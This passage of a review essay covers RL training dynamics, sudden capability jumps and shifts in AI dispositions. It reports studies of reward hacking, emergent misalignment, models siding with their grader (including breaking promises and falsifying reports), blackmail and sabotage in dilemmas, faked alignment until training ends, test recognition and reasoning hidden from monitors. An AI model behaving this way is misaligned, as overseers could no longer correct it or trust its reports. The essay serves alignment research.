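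Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organizations, gives a more detailed framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits spread. It predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake, when the amount of computation is held fixed. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, enough variety could make up for reward-seeking being very rare at the start.

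A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each of 20 updates doubles the odds of any strategy that works in the current environment. With one environment, the odds of a specialized strategy and a general one both grow by a factor of about a million, so whichever started out more common stays ahead. With ten environments and two updates in each, the odds of each specialized strategy grow by a factor of four, while those of the general one still grow by about a million. The general strategy could start 100,000 times rarer than each specialized one and still end up more common than any of them. The shared pathway won the race between pathways described earlier for the same reason.

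This means varied training can produce general strategies in a way that training on one task can't, although a general strategy isn't necessarily highly capable. The model's initial behavior also matters. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, in which the model tries already common strategies more often, so training has more chances to reinforce them.

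The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

### Reading a success rate near zero

Developers can get some warning of a jump by measuring very low success rates precisely. In the success-probability model, where p is the success rate, 1/p falls almost linearly during the plateau, so developers could use two good measurements to estimate roughly when the jump will come. If the success rate starts at 0.1 per cent, it is still only 0.2 per cent halfway through the wait and about 1 per cent after nine-tenths of it.

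A test with 100 attempts would probably show no success at the halfway point. With 10,000 attempts, a developer would expect about 10 successes at the start and 20 halfway through, barely enough to distinguish the trend from chance. Training can supply this many attempts, since the HAS run generated about 10,000 answers every 13 steps. But developers need to count successes separately for each kind of problem. Sun and colleagues warn that averages over a mixed collection hide what happens on the hardest problems.

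Partial credit is a less reliable warning. On both HAS and PREPEND, the share of test cases passed rose and then levelled off, but only HAS later jumped. A few complete solutions had begun to appear on HAS, and that difference was more informative. Success on shorter versions of a task may also give warning. In the theorem on mixed difficulties, each step becomes more reliable while long problems still fail.

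The weights may provide another signal. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the gain in reasoning comes from a single direction of weight change, and that the weights move along it roughly linearly during training. Extrapolating this trend to later weights gave the final performance in fewer training steps. However, a run in which every answer fails has no such trend to extrapolate.

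All these methods require developers to know which ability or trait to measure. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its October 2026 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*.

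## When dispositions change abruptly

A sudden gain in ability would worry people much less if a model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do or aim at, stayed the same. Soares doubts that it would, because good reasoning can serve any goal. But his argument doesn't explain how a disposition already trained into a network could disappear while training continues. The experiments on grokking and induction heads don't explain this either, because a network that adds numbers or continues patterns has no goals.

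### How training could replace a model's goals

Samin suggests in *Sharp Left Turn* that, early in reinforcement learning, a network might contain many rough methods that together pursue some goals fairly well. Each update would strengthen the methods that help most with the training tasks, and these may be the ones that are best at planning. The whole network would come to resemble its most capable parts, whose goals may differ from those the parts had pursued together. Samin also allows for a faster version in which a coherent agent forms alongside the rough methods and then takes over, much as the general method of addition did during grokking. Either way, the new mechanism stores its goals in a different form, and the gradient favours its competence without preserving the old mechanism's goals.

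Some simple algebra shows what this would involve. Let u and v be the strengths of the old and new mechanisms, and suppose the model does well in training whenever u + v = 1. Now consider a situation that never comes up in training, such as a real attempt to shut the model down. If the old mechanism would cooperate to degree g and the new one to degree h, the model's overall cooperation is

B = ug + vh

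The training error doesn't depend on g or h, so gradient descent leaves both unchanged. If g = 1 and h = 0, cooperation falls from 1 to 0 as fast as the new mechanism replaces the old one, and the training score doesn't reflect the drop.

Next, suppose that one per cent of the training examples do involve shutdown, each with an error of ½(1 − B)². Once the new mechanism has taken over, and if its strength stays fixed at 1, its cooperation improves at the rate

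dh/dt = 0.01(1 − h)

It takes about 230 units of time to reach 90 per cent, whereas abilities in the solvable models rose in about 2. So even well-aimed alignment training could lag far behind a jump in abilities, although it would eventually catch up.

This calculation assumes the new mechanism starts with no tendency to cooperate. If the new mechanism reused the parts of the network that had made the old one cooperative, h would start near 1 and the model would lose little of that tendency. Samin offers no evidence on this point and acknowledges that he hasn't worked on the problem.

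*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* tells a related story about a mesa-optimizer, a part of a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Suppose a network has memorized the best action for every situation in a complicated environment. Pressure toward simpler solutions would let a small planning circuit take over some of those situations whenever

complexity of the memorized actions > complexity of the planner + complexity of specifying when to use it

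A better planner could take over decisions in more situations. Training requires only that it choose the same actions as before, so its preferences in situations outside training are arbitrary. The essay suggests that a planner far better than the method it replaced would have spare capacity, which it might use to work out how training selects it. It might then act as if it shared its developers' goals until the selection stopped.

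A commenter on the essay objected that grokking arises in set-ups that differ materially from language-model training, so it doesn't supply the mechanism. The commenter sees grokking as a hint of a more basic tendency of training to favour simple, general solutions once there is enough data. The objection is a serious problem for the essay's starting point, because developers don't normally train a language model until it has memorized an ideal set of actions. It is less of a problem for the broader idea that one mechanism can displace another, because the BERT experiments found a model switching between strategies early in training on ordinary text.

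### Which generalizes further

Beren Millidge thinks alignment is unlikely to fall behind capabilities. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), he argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one, and young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the reward model that scores a language model's answers is often just a small addition to a large network, which suggests that judging requires little beyond what the network already has. People also write about their values constantly, so a language model learns about them with almost no extra training. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but caution alone won't help it achieve something it doesn't know how to do.

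These are good reasons to expect capable models to understand people's goals, but weaker reasons to expect the models to share them. Soares and Samin doubt that they will. Millidge says he does not fully understand how to instil values in systems that act partly from trained habit. He also warns that a model trained hard against a reward model may find its flaws, especially if the reward model is much less powerful. A sudden leap in the trained model's capability would widen that difference in power.

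*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, makes the opposite case. Yudkowsky had argued that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than wrong goals, and the essay extends this argument to what happens after training. A model might learn from flawed data to expect that answers to logarithm problems start with a 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the error and drop that expectation. A model might also learn from flawed ratings to like making people dependent on it. Nothing in the outside world shows that this desire is a mistake, and whether the model rejects it depends on its other desires.

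The essay adds that training may favour the wrong goals even when developers think they are rewarding the right ones. An AI with humanlike concern for others might wonder whether endless calculus exercises are worth its effort, and training might then favour an AI that simply does them. Ability is easier to train, because almost any task teaches some of it. If a developer accidentally replaced weather records with Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still know more than before.

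One answer is that a model that wants to have the values its developers intended would treat its own flaws as errors. The essay accepts this but says developers would first have to instil that desire strongly enough to outweigh the model's other desires. So the two sides disagree more about whether training can produce a sound disposition than about whether one would survive a capability jump.

Byrnes tries to reconcile them in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* by asking how closely people supervise the AI. People can have preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. If people stay involved in nearly every step, they can judge each new option as it appears, and Millidge's argument works well. An AI that learns on its own for long periods keeps producing options and ideas that nobody has judged.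 It may also rethink what it wants, and a motivation that worked before may not survive.

Byrnes expects developers to build such systems eventually. He leans toward pessimism but does not consider failure certain, and he thinks the outcome depends on how the AI learns. A commenter was more hopeful, arguing that developers can fix problems as they find them if each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last. Byrnes replied that a system's abilities can grow enormously without anyone improving the system, as human history shows.

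He also argues that observing today's models can't settle the dispute, because they come from before the turn. Observing them can still show how quickly a disposition can change and how far the change spreads.

### Narrow training and broad misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, summarizes this and later work. For instance, models that learned to write insecure code could also begin to give harmful advice, deceive people or sabotage safety research. A common explanation is that the training selects a harmful persona, or character, that then influences what the model does in many fields.

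This differs from the process Samin describes, in which a more capable mechanism takes over. But it shows that training on only one kind of behaviour can shift a disposition across many kinds.

The shift can also be abrupt. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), another team found in 2025 that models of several families and sizes learned to be misaligned within a narrow window of training steps. The team, led by Edward Turner, used a form of fine-tuning called rank-1 LoRA, which freezes a table of weights W and trains only a small addition to it:

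W + baᵀ

Here b is a column of numbers and aᵀ is a row, and their product is a table the same size as W. Products like this also caused the plateaus in the solvable models, so some of the abruptness may come from the fine-tuning method and not from anything special about misalignment.

According to the same paper, Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed well after the size of the gradient peaked. A peak could therefore give early warning, although it would show only that the model was learning something quickly, not what. The paper proposes that the delay follows a law like the one Truong and colleagues found for grokking, but nobody has yet proved this for alignment fine-tuning.

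In these experiments, researchers deliberately trained models on bad behaviour. Misalignment that appears while developers are trying to make a model more capable would be closer to the sharp left turn. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied such a case involving reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Broad misalignment rose when a model learned to cheat on its training tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task.

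Changing the wording of training prompts can reduce the effect. In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, so that a model that cheats is doing what they asked, and they leave the request out afterwards. The model can still learn how to cheat, so the drop in broad misalignment suggests that much of the harm comes from learning to act against what developers want.

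Inoculation prompting is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues note that models trained this way can still generalize badly. In a separate study of the method, Anthropic found that effective prompts may be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the benefit.

### Siding with the grader

A model that acts to get its grader's approval behaves just like an aligned model as long as the grader rewards what developers intend. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs about the grader. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including news articles and company memos, in which the grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped.

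If R is how often a copy shows the behaviour in question, the measure of siding with the grader is

ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

where R₁ comes from the copy that believes the grader wants the behaviour, and R₂ from the copy that believes the other authority wants it. A positive result means that the model tends to follow the grader. The researchers first tried this on three models that they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right one, but on three of four tests it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users slightly preferred the grader.

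They then applied the method to four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a capabilities-focused run with no safety training. Most of the fictional preferences concerned harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The checkpoints' choices between those other authorities changed comparatively little.

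In another experiment, a supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then had to choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. The documents had taught some copies of the model that the grader rewarded finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and had taught the others the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
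|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

When the late checkpoint expected the grader to reward honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early one did. So further training had made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward, rather than simply making it less honest. A developer whose tests seemed to reward honesty would have seen an improvement, which is close to what Soares means by alignment that turns out to be shallow. A similar pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

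Later checkpoints might also respond more strongly because they absorb the documents better or reason for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these and other explanations and found none that adequately accounted for the change. But the effect may depend on how developers train a model, since the attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3 failed. Deliberately training two models to reward hack also affected them very differently. For one choice of programming style, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

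### When good behaviour carries over

Good behaviour can generalise too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

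A much less similar kind of training worked as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. Its examples showed Claude advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. The most important step in preparing the examples was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although neither contained the dilemmas. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

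Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of training data on the same dilemmas, so the best results may partly reflect picking the highest scorers. A separate automated audit provides a check on this. The model trained on advice scored best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, while direct training on dilemmas did not reduce misalignment there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

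Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar carry-over using reinforcement learning. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. In 44 of 53 independent tests, the model did better than one trained on the usual data with the same amount of computation, and it did clearly worse in only three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including some for deception and cheating in code. The broadly trained model also kept more of its good behaviour after the researchers trained it to give unsafe medical answers.

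Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding documents about misaligned AIs between pretraining and the final stages of training. The documents made the model less aligned in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason. In more realistic tests, it made no substantial difference whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AIs. Kutasov and colleagues found a longer-lasting effect, perhaps because they followed their documents with reinforcement learning that targeted harmful behaviour. If so, their result doesn't show that the effect would survive training aimed only at capability.

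Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since the most direct training they tried also generalized poorly. Alignment training can carry over to situations far from those it covered, but developers can't yet rely on this. Kutasov and colleagues also say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods work as models become more capable.

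### Shifts without a leap in capability

None of these studies shows a model losing its alignment during a broad leap in capability. The fine-tuning experiments changed the dispositions of models that were already capable, and cheating on training tasks is a narrow skill. The o3 study comes closest, because the model's disposition shifted during training meant to improve its abilities. But four checkpoints show only a general upward trend, and the honesty experiment compared just two. That run also included no safety training, so it can't show whether safety training would have kept the model aligned as its abilities improved.

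Researchers could test Samin's mechanism using a jump they already know how to produce, such as the one Sun and colleagues found on factory-building problems. They could first train the model to be honest in unrelated situations, then measure its honesty at closely spaced checkpoints before, during and after the jump. If honesty dropped during the jump and slowly recovered, that would support the idea that new mechanisms arrive without the old goals. If honesty stayed the same, the new skill probably used the existing disposition. Because the skill is narrow, the result would only suggest what might happen in a jump across many fields.

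The best evidence of abrupt change comes from Turner's team, who found it both in the fine-tuned weights and in how misaligned the models became. Most of the other studies compare models only before and after training, so they can't show how quickly the change happened.

In every case gradient descent adjusted a single model step by step, but the idea of a harmful persona also involves a kind of selection among characters. If a network can already play several characters, a modest change to its weights may make a different one dominant. Many behaviours would then change together because they depend on the same character, much as one shared pathway can improve many tasks. This would explain why shifts in disposition have been much broader than the sudden gains in ability seen in experiments. It also makes it more plausible that the existing character, whether good or bad, would guide a new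 ability.

Developers have some ways to notice a shift before it does harm. They can read a model's written reasoning, where the late o3 checkpoint often stated that it was choosing what the grader would reward. They can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which such a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about grading in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training.

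Greater capability can make these warnings harder to get. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a question about graders as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers wanted. A jump in capability could therefore hide a change in disposition even if it didn't cause the change.
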